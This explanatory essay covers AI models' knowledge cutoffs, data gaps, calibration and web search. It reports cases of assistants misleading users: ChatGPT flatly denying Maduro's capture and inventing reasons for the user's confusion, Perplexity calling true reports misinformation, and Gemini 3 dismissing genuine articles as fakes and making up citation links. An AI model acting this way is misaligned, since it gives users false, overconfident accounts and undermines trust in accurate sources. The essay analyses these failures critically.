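# Should AI models disclose the limits of their knowledge cutoff and data coverage?

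## What a knowledge cutoff and a gap in training data are

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. That text also covers some countries, languages and subjects far more fully than others, which leaves gaps. People still ask assistants about last week's news and about villages with a single web page. Developers have to decide whether the assistant should tell them that a question falls outside its training data, and in what words. That decision is partly technical, because an assistant can only disclose a gap it can detect.

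### How facts get into a model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. This is repeated over an enormous amount of text. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for its downloadable gpt-oss models. The process never stores a fact as a record with a date and a source. If thousands of pages name the same person as mayor of a city, the model retains this only in that the name becomes the likely continuation of a sentence about the city's mayor.

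In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and added invented passages to the text it was learning from, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. After every training step, they measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from these passages. The probability jumped after each encounter, then fell back as training moved on to other text. On this account, a model retains a fact when the fact appears often enough for the small gains to build up faster than they fade. Facts that appear on only a handful of pages mostly aren't retained.

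Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall falls off as text gets scarcer. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of published works down to subjects with fewer than 50, and an automatic checker looked up each reference in scholarly catalogues. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references roughly followed this formula:

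quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much text about it the model saw. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 adds as much inside the brackets as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Model size and the number of works together explained 60% of the variation. Exact references are a harsh test of memory and S is only a proxy, but recall in these data weakens gradually, with no threshold at which it suddenly stops. At the bottom of the range, the smallest models still produced references, which they made up by following a template. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same failure more generally, with models outputting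 something common and plausible when their trace of a rare fact is weak.

### Gaps in time and gaps in coverage

A time gap opens because the developer has to stop collecting text before training and releasing the model, and people then use it for months or years. OpenAI's sample instructions for gpt-oss give a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of 28 June 2025, a gap of about a year. Most large developers publish a cutoff date, known as the reported cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's demonstrated knowledge of a particular subject ends, can be much earlier. One reason may be that models learn less from the few pages covering a recent change than from the many pages written before it. For example, if a mayor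 takes office a month before the cutoff, only a few pages in the training data name the new mayor, while years of pages name the predecessor.

A coverage gap is a place, language, group or subject for which the training data contain little text, whatever the date. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* groups coverage gaps with those left by a knowledge cutoff, describing a model's knowledge as thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche". In practice, a cutoff is easier to describe, because a month and year roughly define it, while coverage gaps have no such short description.

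Users often can't see a model's knowledge cutoff or the gaps in its training data. A model names the mayor of a fishing town in the same tone as the mayor of a capital, even if its training data covers the town poorly. And someone who has to ask who the mayor is usually won't know that a new one took office after the cutoff.

### What post-training, the system prompt and web search change

After pre-training, developers use example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the raw predictor into an assistant, a process called post-training. This material can be newer than the pre-training text, so the model may learn scattered facts from after the cutoff. Post-training can also teach a model to hedge or abstain on rare subjects, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* notes.

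Neither stage gives the model today's date, which it needs to work out that its information is old. The date usually comes from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The system prompt can also supply the cutoff or a few recent facts. In September 2024, developers noticed that OpenAI was adding a sentence to their own system prompts for GPT-4o mini, a small model, stating that its training data ran to October 2023. A member of OpenAI's staff confirmed this in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, writing that without the sentence the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge" and makes more mistakes about the past year.

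The developers were unhappy. In some programs that had nothing to do with dates, the model now replied to the added sentence instead of the input, confirming that its knowledge ran to October 2023. One developer pointed out that the sentence could conflict with newer documents that a program had fetched for the model. LivePerson, which sells customer-service software, had to warn its clients about stray mentions of the cutoff in the model's output.

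A stated cutoff date can also be wrong. The forum user dmarkin reported, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, that the system prompt for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave a cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI's documentation gave August 31, 2025. According to dmarkin, the model repeated the June 2024 date when asked (its self-reported cutoff) and would not confirm later facts. A second user reproduced the behaviour. Disclosure made the assistant worse in this case, because it disclaimed up to fourteen months of knowledge that it may well have had.

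Web search can get around a knowledge cutoff or a gap in training data for many questions, but the model first has to decide to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Swapping the system prompts of three OpenAI models changed their search rates, in one case from 63% to 48%, but most of the difference between models remained.

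Many of those prompts needed no search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) isolates the cases that do. A later version of the paper, with tests from August 2026, has 288 questions about things like who now runs a company, each with an answer that changed after the models' cutoffs. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of them. Every answer given without a search was wrong. Some searches also failed, usually because of a badly framed query or an outdated or weak source, and no model got more than 72% of the questions right overall.

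Part of what triggers a search seems to be wording. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, which as far as they could tell postdated the training data of the five models tested. When a question contained a cue such as a year or the word "current", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time. Without one they searched 77–82% of the time, though their memories were no better on those questions. Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, rarely searched at all. On the 152 questions where it had a search tool and left it unused, it chose "not enough information to answer" 90 times, which looks like noticing the gap and then doing nothing about it. (The comparison isn't clean. Mistral Small had an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, and a fault in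 the test code kept that instruction from GPT-5 mini.)

### Five ways to answer one question

In the invented town of Port Ellery, Ana Ruiz was mayor when the model's training data ended in January 2026. Tom Adeyemi beat Ruiz in an election that May. In October, a user asks the model who the mayor is.

| What the assistant does | What the user reads |
| --- | --- |
| Answers as if nothing were missing | "The mayor of Port Ellery is Ana Ruiz." |
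| Adds a general disclaimer | "The mayor of Port Ellery is Ana Ruiz. My information may be incomplete or out of date." |
| Adds a caveat specific to the question | "Ana Ruiz was mayor in January 2026, where my information ends. The town was due to vote in May, so this may have changed." |
| Abstains | "I don't know who the mayor of Port Ellery is at the moment." |
| Searches | "Tom Adeyemi, who won the election in May 2026." |

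The first two answers contain the same false sentence. The second adds a true disclaimer, but it would be just as true if attached to an answer about the boiling point of water, so it gives the user no particular reason to doubt what the model says about the mayor. The third answer is entirely correct, even though the model doesn't know who won. To give that answer, the model needs to know roughly when its training data ends, what today's date is, and that Port Ellery elects its mayors. Without any one of these, it falls back to one of the first two answers.

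Abstaining is safe here but a little wasteful, because Ruiz's name would have given the user somewhere to start. A search gives the best answer if the model runs one and finds a current page. If it finds an old page, the model will name Ruiz again and cite that page.

Suppose instead that Port Ellery has 400 inhabitants and almost no presence online. The election calendar wouldn't help then, because the model may never have learned the right name for any year. To give a specific caveat, the model would have to say that it has seen very little about the town. That requires some sense of how little it knows, which no system prompt can provide for every town.

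### Calibration

Researchers test for that sense by asking a model how confident it is in its answers and counting how often they are right. A model is well calibrated if the two match, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. If only five out of ten such answers are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated confidence and what happened:

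Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. In the overconfident case, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong answer adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Five of each add up to 3.4, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.34.

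| Confidence stated on ten answers | Right answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on all ten | 8 | none | 0.16 |
| 80% on all ten | 5 | 30 points | 0.34 |
| 50% on all ten | 5 | none | 0.25 |
| 80% on five, 20% on the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the rest | none | 0.16 |

The last two rows matter most for disclosure. Both models get half their answers right and are perfectly calibrated. The first of the two gives every answer 50% confidence, which doesn't help a user decide which ones to check. A general disclaimer has the same weakness. The model in the last row gives its good answers higher confidence than its bad ones, so it gets a better Brier score.

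The formula can also help check published results. On 783 questions that the models could in principle answer from memory, Kale found that turning on search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 73% to 87% but worsened its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.41. Kale attributes the worse score to overconfidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that was right 87% of the time and assigned 100% confidence to every answer would score only 0.13. Search may well inflate confidence, but these figures need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

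### Silence and its alternative

The argument for disclosure starts from the fact that the assistant, or at least its developer, has some idea of where the training data end, while the user sees only a fluent sentence. If that sentence is a year out of date, the user may write to the wrong mayor or follow withdrawn medical advice. Not mentioning the gap is then misleading even if the model "believed" every word, since a plain present-tense answer implies that somebody has grounds for it now. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors.

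However, almost anything a model states from memory could in principle have changed. An assistant that mentioned this every time would make its answers harder to find, and readers would learn to skip the warning even when it mattered. When the answer is correct, a caveat also leads users to check it needlessly or give up on a tool that was right. If the assistant can search, looking up the fact is more useful than a paragraph about its cutoff.

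OpenAI faced both pressures in 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut back "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing in response to user feedback. In August, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec.

The two positions are compatible in principle, since hardly anyone defends adding caveats to every answer or to none. Caveats that appear only where the model's knowledge runs out would satisfy both. But once users learn that the assistant flags its doubtful answers, they will assume that an unflagged answer has been checked. A model that flags only half of its gaps will then mislead them more about the other half than a model that never flagged anything.

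## ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture and Gemini 3's wrong year

An assistant can deny new facts as well as repeat outdated ones. On 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid, and two of them, including ChatGPT, replied that it had never happened. About seven weeks earlier, a researcher trying out Google's Gemini 3 had failed to convince it that the year was 2025. ChatGPT and Gemini 3 lacked the information because their training data ended too early, but neither told the user this.

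### What the chatbots replied

Brian Barrett, WIRED's executive editor, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, about Maduro's capture. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then suggested the user might have been confused by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or a mix-up between sanctions and military action. Perplexity objected to the question's premise and told Barrett that such reports "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus.

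A chatbot asked about an event newer than its training data can deny the event, state its cutoff and then search (saying something like "my information ends in September 2024, let me check"), or search straight away and answer with sources. When the Indian outlet Republic World (2026) asked chatbots about Maduro's capture on 5 January, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok all confirmed it with sources, while ChatGPT treated the reports as speculative.

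Stating the cutoff first is most useful when the search fails or finds nothing. The user then knows why the chatbot has no answer and is less likely to take that as evidence that the event didn't happen.

### Denying an event and having no information about it

When ChatGPT said "That didn't happen" about Maduro's capture, it made a claim about Venezuela. "I have no information on that" would have been true, because it describes only the model's training data. Missing information supports a denial only on the assumption that the data would mention the event if it had happened.

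Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that premise. Let p be the probability of the event before the model consults its memory, and let d be the chance that the event, if real, would have left a trace in what the model learned. If the model finds no trace, then:

P(happened | no trace) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The table sets p at 50% and uses made-up values of d.

| Event the user asks about | d | Probability that it happened, given no trace |
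| --- | --- | --- |
| A president's capture, two years before the cutoff | 0.99 | 1% |
| A new mayor in a town of 400, two years before the cutoff | 0.10 | 47% |
| Anything after the cutoff | 0 | 50% |

If a model has no information about a president being captured two years before its cutoff, it can fairly deny that the capture happened. For an event after the cutoff, that lack of information isn't evidence and shouldn't change the estimated probability that the event happened. ChatGPT treated an event after its cutoff as though it came before. The small-town example shows that a gap in coverage can lead to the same mistake.

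The starting probability can be low for other reasons. A US raid to seize a sitting president would have sounded unlikely to most people in 2025, and a chatbot has good reason to be wary of dramatic claims. Some of what people were sharing about this very event was fake. PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in clips of Venezuelans supposedly celebrating, and EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) traced some of the pictures to Google's AI tools. A chatbot that accepted whatever a user presupposed would have vouched for those too. But "I have no information on that" is a sound reply to the true report and to the fake picture alike, at least until the chatbot has searched. (Anthropic has a written rule for Claude on claims it can't verify.)

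A user who reads that the chatbot has no information will probably look elsewhere, but one who reads that the story is misinformation has a reason to distrust the newspapers that reported it correctly. The CJR analysis makes this point about Perplexity's reply, though it also calls the reply technically accurate because Perplexity wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, since the date qualifies one sentence at most, and Perplexity had already stated, without a date, that no such invasion had occurred. The reply did technically disclose how old its information was, but in a place where that didn't help the reader.

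### Why the cutoff is only part of the explanation

WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Marcus similarly told Barrett that language models on their own are stuck at the time of their training.

The Tow Center disagreed. Its researchers asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days. The Tow Center argues that if the cutoff were the real constraint, the answers would have been consistently out of date. It attributes the error to ChatGPT's inconsistent use of search.

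One retry is weak evidence for that, especially since it came two days later, when there was far more coverage to find. Marcus got correct answers within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. The Republic World test counts somewhat against a patch, because ChatGPT was still hedging on 5 January, the same day it answered the Tow Center correctly, but the questions were worded differently, so this isn't conclusive either. As late as April, the personal blog In That Howling Infinite published *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), which includes a long conversation in which ChatGPT kept denying Maduro's fall. When chatbots were first getting web access, the Reuters Institute had already observed that identical prompts to ChatGPT could produce different outputs over time, for reasons users couldn't see.

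The Tow Center could describe only in outline how chatbots decide when to search. A live search uses computing power and makes the user wait, so the companies don't run one for every question. Instead, an automated router determines from the prompt and its context whether to call the search tool. The companies don't disclose how their routers work, and the rules probably change often. A router can wrongly classify a question as answerable from training data. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave WIRED another reason, which was that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that Perplexity used less computation on the question and may have answered from stale data.

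The wording of the question may also have contributed. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that some models search less when a question lacks a time cue. A question that treats the capture as a settled fact may lack one, even though it concerns that morning's news.

ChatGPT's training data ended before the raid, and a routing error could be why it didn't search the web. But neither explains why it denied that the raid happened. A model with no training data or search results about an event can still answer that it has no information, which would have prevented the false statement even if the router failed.

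The Tow Center calls the failure a "product defect" because OpenAI and Perplexity advertise up-to-date answers. It also objects to advice that leaves users to guess when a chatbot is working from old data. The companies could reply that searching on every prompt would be slow and expensive, and that most don't need it. A narrower, much cheaper rule could require a chatbot to search before denying that a reported event happened, and to say "I can't confirm this" when it has no search tool.

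### How chatbots handled news later in 2026

Chatbots with search now do well on ordinary news questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit that put 2,100 multiple-choice questions, written by researchers from same-day BBC reports, to six chatbots between 9 and 22 February. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 95.0%. When the chatbots had to write out their answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

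Search caused most of the remaining mistakes. In over 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the chatbot either found nothing relevant or relied on a different source about the same broad topic. Hindi had the lowest accuracy, with 79.3% of answers correct, compared with roughly 89% to 91% for each of the other five BBC services. The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their search tools often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page, and the answers gave little or no sign of the switch. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia about 80 times a day, more than any other site. So an assistant that searches may still have gaps to disclose in what its search tool can find.

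The researchers also added a single false detail to some questions about US and Canadian news. Grok 4 still answered 70.0% of them correctly, and GPT-5 only 19.0%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing the falsehood did not guarantee a right answer. The Maduro case was the reverse, because the model rejected a true premise in WIRED's question. Making a chatbot more sceptical would help with false premises but make the Maduro error more common, while checking the premise could help with both.

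Search has also made chatbots less likely to decline to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in circulation. The Decoder reports that they declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of answers repeating the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. If all the other answers debunked the claim, debunking rose from 51% to 65%, slightly less than the rise in false answers. These prompts are unusually hard, though, because they concern subjects on which someone has planted misleading pages for the search to find.

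Results from an August 2026 test look better. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were more reliable at this than search engines. NPR and NewsGuard based the 30 questions on stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many of the stories were probably newer than the models' training data. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

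The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a more negative analysis the same month. Over five months, it asked several models about fake content and false claims online and recorded 39 major errors. It found the chatbots unreliable on breaking news. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim, when a correct page was already available. Full Fact's figure counts only errors, so it doesn't contradict NPR's finding that most answers were good. A study by the company Forum AI also found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

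### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Gemini 3 made a broader mistake than ChatGPT when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to Karpathy's account, quoted at length in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model denied that it was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries from that year, it dismissed them as AI-generated and pointed to supposed "dead giveaways", including small details in the thumbnails of an image search.

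Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. Once it was on, the model looked up the date and accepted it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had pre-training data only through 2024 and apologised for its earlier behaviour.

The articles Karpathy pasted in and the pages the search returned were much the same kind of evidence from different sources. A user can forge an article, so a model has some reason to trust its own search tool more. But Gemini went well beyond withholding judgement when it claimed to have found flaws in genuine documents, much as ChatGPT later made up an explanation for the user's "confusion".

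Karpathy thought the cause might be an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt, which a correct date might have fixed. Later reports make that explanation less likely. In February 2026 a user of Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts of its reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). Search was on, and the prompt included the date, 12 February 2026. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the news reports as "alternate reality or satire". Asked about another recent event, it concluded that the search results were simulated and that somebody was testing it, citing the date in the prompt as evidence.

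This user nearly always got a reasonable answer eventually, so the main harm was wasted computation. The reply about Hegseth rightly left out the doubts, which were mistaken. The harm can be greater without a working search. In the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Gemini to convert a website in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, but every link the user checked was dead. Gemini had made them up, and its explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user working, current links.

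### Two current years in one model

A model can read today's date in its prompt and still treat the present as fiction. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by a Stanford group (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), partly explains why. The group measured a model's sense of the current year in two ways and found that the results can differ.

One measure relies on grammar. The researchers give the model the fragment "In [year] there" and look at the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there", the model favours "was" or "were". After a year far enough ahead, it favours "is", "are" or "will". The associative current year is the first year y for which

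P(past tense | y) < P(present or future tense | y)

The declarative current year is the year the model gives when asked. The researchers measured it by averaging the model's answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that opens with the current year.

Models learn the associative year during pre-training, from the tenses that text uses with each year. Text written up to 2023, for example, mostly puts 2019 in the past tense and 2027 in the future. The group tested this on OLMo2, a later version of OLMo, by counting how often each year appeared with each tense in its training data. When OLMo2 moved to a second, more curated set of pre-training text, the year implied by the counts moved later. The associative year did too, going from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version of the model. Across 13 models that had been through pre-training only, the associative year missed the training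 cutoff by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for an older method based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

The small OLMo2 learned its declarative year later, during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations. After pre-training, its answers averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the example conversations. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those conversations, the model gave the year as 2223.

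They then tried to correct the date the way developers do, by putting "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt. They tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on a version of the small OLMo2 fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year matched it in 1.7%.

The likely reason is that the model's stated year and its choice of tense depend on different processes. A model that has learned to use its system prompt can answer a direct question about the year by copying the year from the prompt. The tense it chooses after "In 2019 there" depends on an association between years and tenses learned in pre-training. In the larger OLMo2, the researchers traced this association to a single direction in the model's internal activity at the year. Replacing that signal with the one for another year changed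 the predicted tense to match. They found no comparably stable mechanism for the stated year. Editing the model's parameters could shift either the stated year or the year implied by its tenses, but an edit that shifted one left the other almost unchanged.

Gemini's reasoning in February fits this explanation. The model could quote the date in its prompt, yet it still treated 2026 as the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy when they discuss the harm a flawed sense of the current time can do. They did not test Gemini, though, and other causes are possible. Gemini's reasoning repeatedly raised the idea of a test, possibly because the model was trained on too many staged scenarios. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suspected a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

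The 1.7% figure represents six of 351 target years and comes from a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Whatever year the prompt stated, the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so no more than 12 targets could have matched. Most of the failures therefore come from prompts that gave years far outside that range, such as 1900 or 2250. A real assistant needs to adjust its assumed year by only a year or two, and the evidence there is less bleak. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the associative year was also 2029.

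Larger models gave mixed results on the same 351 targets:

| Model | Declarative year matched | Associative year matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model did far better than the 9-billion-parameter one on the associative year, but the Gemma models did not improve with size. All of these are open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants. A preference for "was" over "will" in a sentence fragment is also not the same as what a model would conclude after reasoning about the date.

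Developers can't learn much by asking a model what year it is, because the model can copy the date from its system prompt and still dismiss last month's news as false. A more informative test would be to show the model a true report from after its cutoff, with search turned off, and see whether it calls the report false or says it can't tell.

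## What Claude is told to say about its cutoff

Anthropic has a written rule for when a user reports an event newer than the model's training data, a situation that ChatGPT and Gemini handled badly. The rule is part of a seven-sentence passage on the knowledge cutoff in the 9 November 2026 version of Claude Opus 5's system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language documentation page, gives the prompt in English.

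Not every conversation with Opus 5 starts from this text. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that it publishes one version per current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including all those with search on. Updates to the prompt also don't reach developers who build Claude into their own software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The passage therefore covers conversations in which Claude can't look anything up, which explains why it keeps sending the user to web search.

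### The rules and the failures behind them

The passage first tells Claude that its "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the end of May 2026. Without that sentence, Claude would have to guess the date from its training data. The other rules all depend on the date being right, and the wrong date in GPT-5.4's system prompt shows what happens when it isn't.

Claude should then answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from today. The software fills in today's date. This rule addresses two errors: treating the end of the training data as the present and, as Gemini did, treating the present as fiction. A well-informed person who had been out of contact since May would avoid both, because they would assume that things had happened since then and would have a fair idea of which facts were likely to have changed.

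A simple model shows what that judgement involves. Suppose a certain kind of fact changes at random, on average once every m years. The probability that it has changed by t years after the cutoff is:

P(changed) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Six months after the cutoff, the formula gives a 12% chance of change for an office that changes hands every four years, 86% for a software version that lasts three months, and zero for the boiling point of water. An informed person can often make a better estimate than the formula, because the dates of some events, such as elections, are known in advance.

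When asked about current officeholders or other news, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. It should not state the answer as current fact or just say "I don't know". In the Port Ellery example, Claude would name Ana Ruiz and add that this may have changed.

Claude is also told that it often can't know "either way" whether something happened after its cutoff, and that it should say so. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about such events that it can't verify without search. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture would have broken this rule, and so would vouching for one of the fake pictures. Claude can still reject some claims from memory, such as a user's report that a politician who died in 2015 gave a speech in July 2026.

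One rule, which isn't tied to a date, is that Claude should say so if it isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant. This is the only sentence in the passage that could help with a question about a village of 400 people, and even here the suggested remedy is to search for "newer information". The passage doesn't mention countries, languages or subjects with little training data.

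Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September and written for a stronger model, has the same passage with a cutoff of June 2026 but goes a little further. When Claude states a web address, figure, name or other fact that it can't verify, it must say so. If it has no real basis for one, it must say that it doesn't know. Either rule, if followed, would have prevented the dead links that Gemini invented in Google's coding tool. The Opus 5 prompt is two months newer and has neither rule.

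The remaining two rules are in tension. Claude should mention its cutoff "only when relevant", so it needn't do so when asked for the boiling point of water. But it should also say when its knowledge "could be superseded", which is true of a city's population, the rules for a visa and the recommended way to install a program. Read literally, the second rule restores most of the disclaimers that the first removes. Anthropic reduces this problem elsewhere in the prompt by asking for brief caveats, with most of the reply on the main answer, but Claude still has to decide what counts as relevant.

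### Facts that Anthropic had to write in

Anthropic has sometimes put a specific fact into the prompt instead of relying on general rules. The prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny this because of its cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election.

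The cutoff can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of Opus 4.6's training data, seven months after the inauguration, so the data very probably included the news. They also included four years of text with Joe Biden as president, and many pages correcting people who said that Trump had won. A rule about events after the cutoff doesn't address an error like this, because the event came before the cutoff. Anthropic dropped the line in April 2026 with Opus 4.7, whose data run to January 2026 and so cover about a year of the presidency.

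The other case involves Anthropic's own products. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. These events came just after Opus 5's cutoff. Under the general rule, Claude would tell a user that it could neither confirm nor deny what had happened to its maker's best-known models, which would sound evasive. Worse, it might dismiss the story as a hoax, because a government forcing an AI company to withdraw its newest models within days of launch sounds implausible.

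The Opus 5 prompt therefore includes a notice with the dates. Claude should confirm the events if asked, and the notice specifies that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". On 9 August 2026, Willison quoted the notice on his blog and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers. In case the notice goes out of date, Anthropic also instructs Claude to check for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website.

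The Fable 5.1 prompt has no such notice, presumably because that model's cutoff is a month later, at the end of June. But its training data could still include the suspension and not the return of access on 1 July.

A smaller correction is that Claude should direct people who need support with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders rather than NEDA, another US charity, which permanently closed its helpline in 2023. This has little to do with any cutoff, since the helpline closed long before Opus 5's training data ends, but older pages recommending the number probably still outnumber those reporting its closure.

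Corrections like these work, but somebody has to notice the error first. Anthropic will notice if Claude names the wrong president, but not if it names the wrong mayor of Port Ellery.

### OpenAI's and Google's guidance

Claude reads its system prompt at the start of a conversation, whereas OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, the company's main public document on model behaviour. The first version, from May 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, according to the summary in the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the February 2025 version it was a "guideline", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

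Guidelines are the weakest rules in the Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explains that context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a user who asks for a one-word answer may have lifted the guideline on uncertainty, which personalisation settings in ChatGPT can also override. "Do not lie" ranks one level higher in thezvi's list, so only an explicit instruction can override it. But a model that repeats an outdated fact in good faith isn't lying, so this rule doesn't cover such errors when the uncertainty guideline is lifted. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

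The August 2026 revision, which added the section on capabilities and limits, also clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's release notes. Distinguishing false premises from unsupported ones would have helped with the Maduro question, whose premise was unsupported but true.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists each model's cutoff in a table, but the model doesn't necessarily have that information when it answers. Google's *プロンプト設計戦略* ("Prompt design strategies") therefore suggests sentences for developers to paste into the system prompt of Gemini 3 Flash. One states that the cutoff is January 2025. Another tells the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries and to remember that the year is 2026. The second sentence will be false from 1 January 2027 in any program whose developer forgets to change it. Anthropic avoids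 this problem by having software insert the date. Neither sentence tells Gemini what to say to users about its cutoff.

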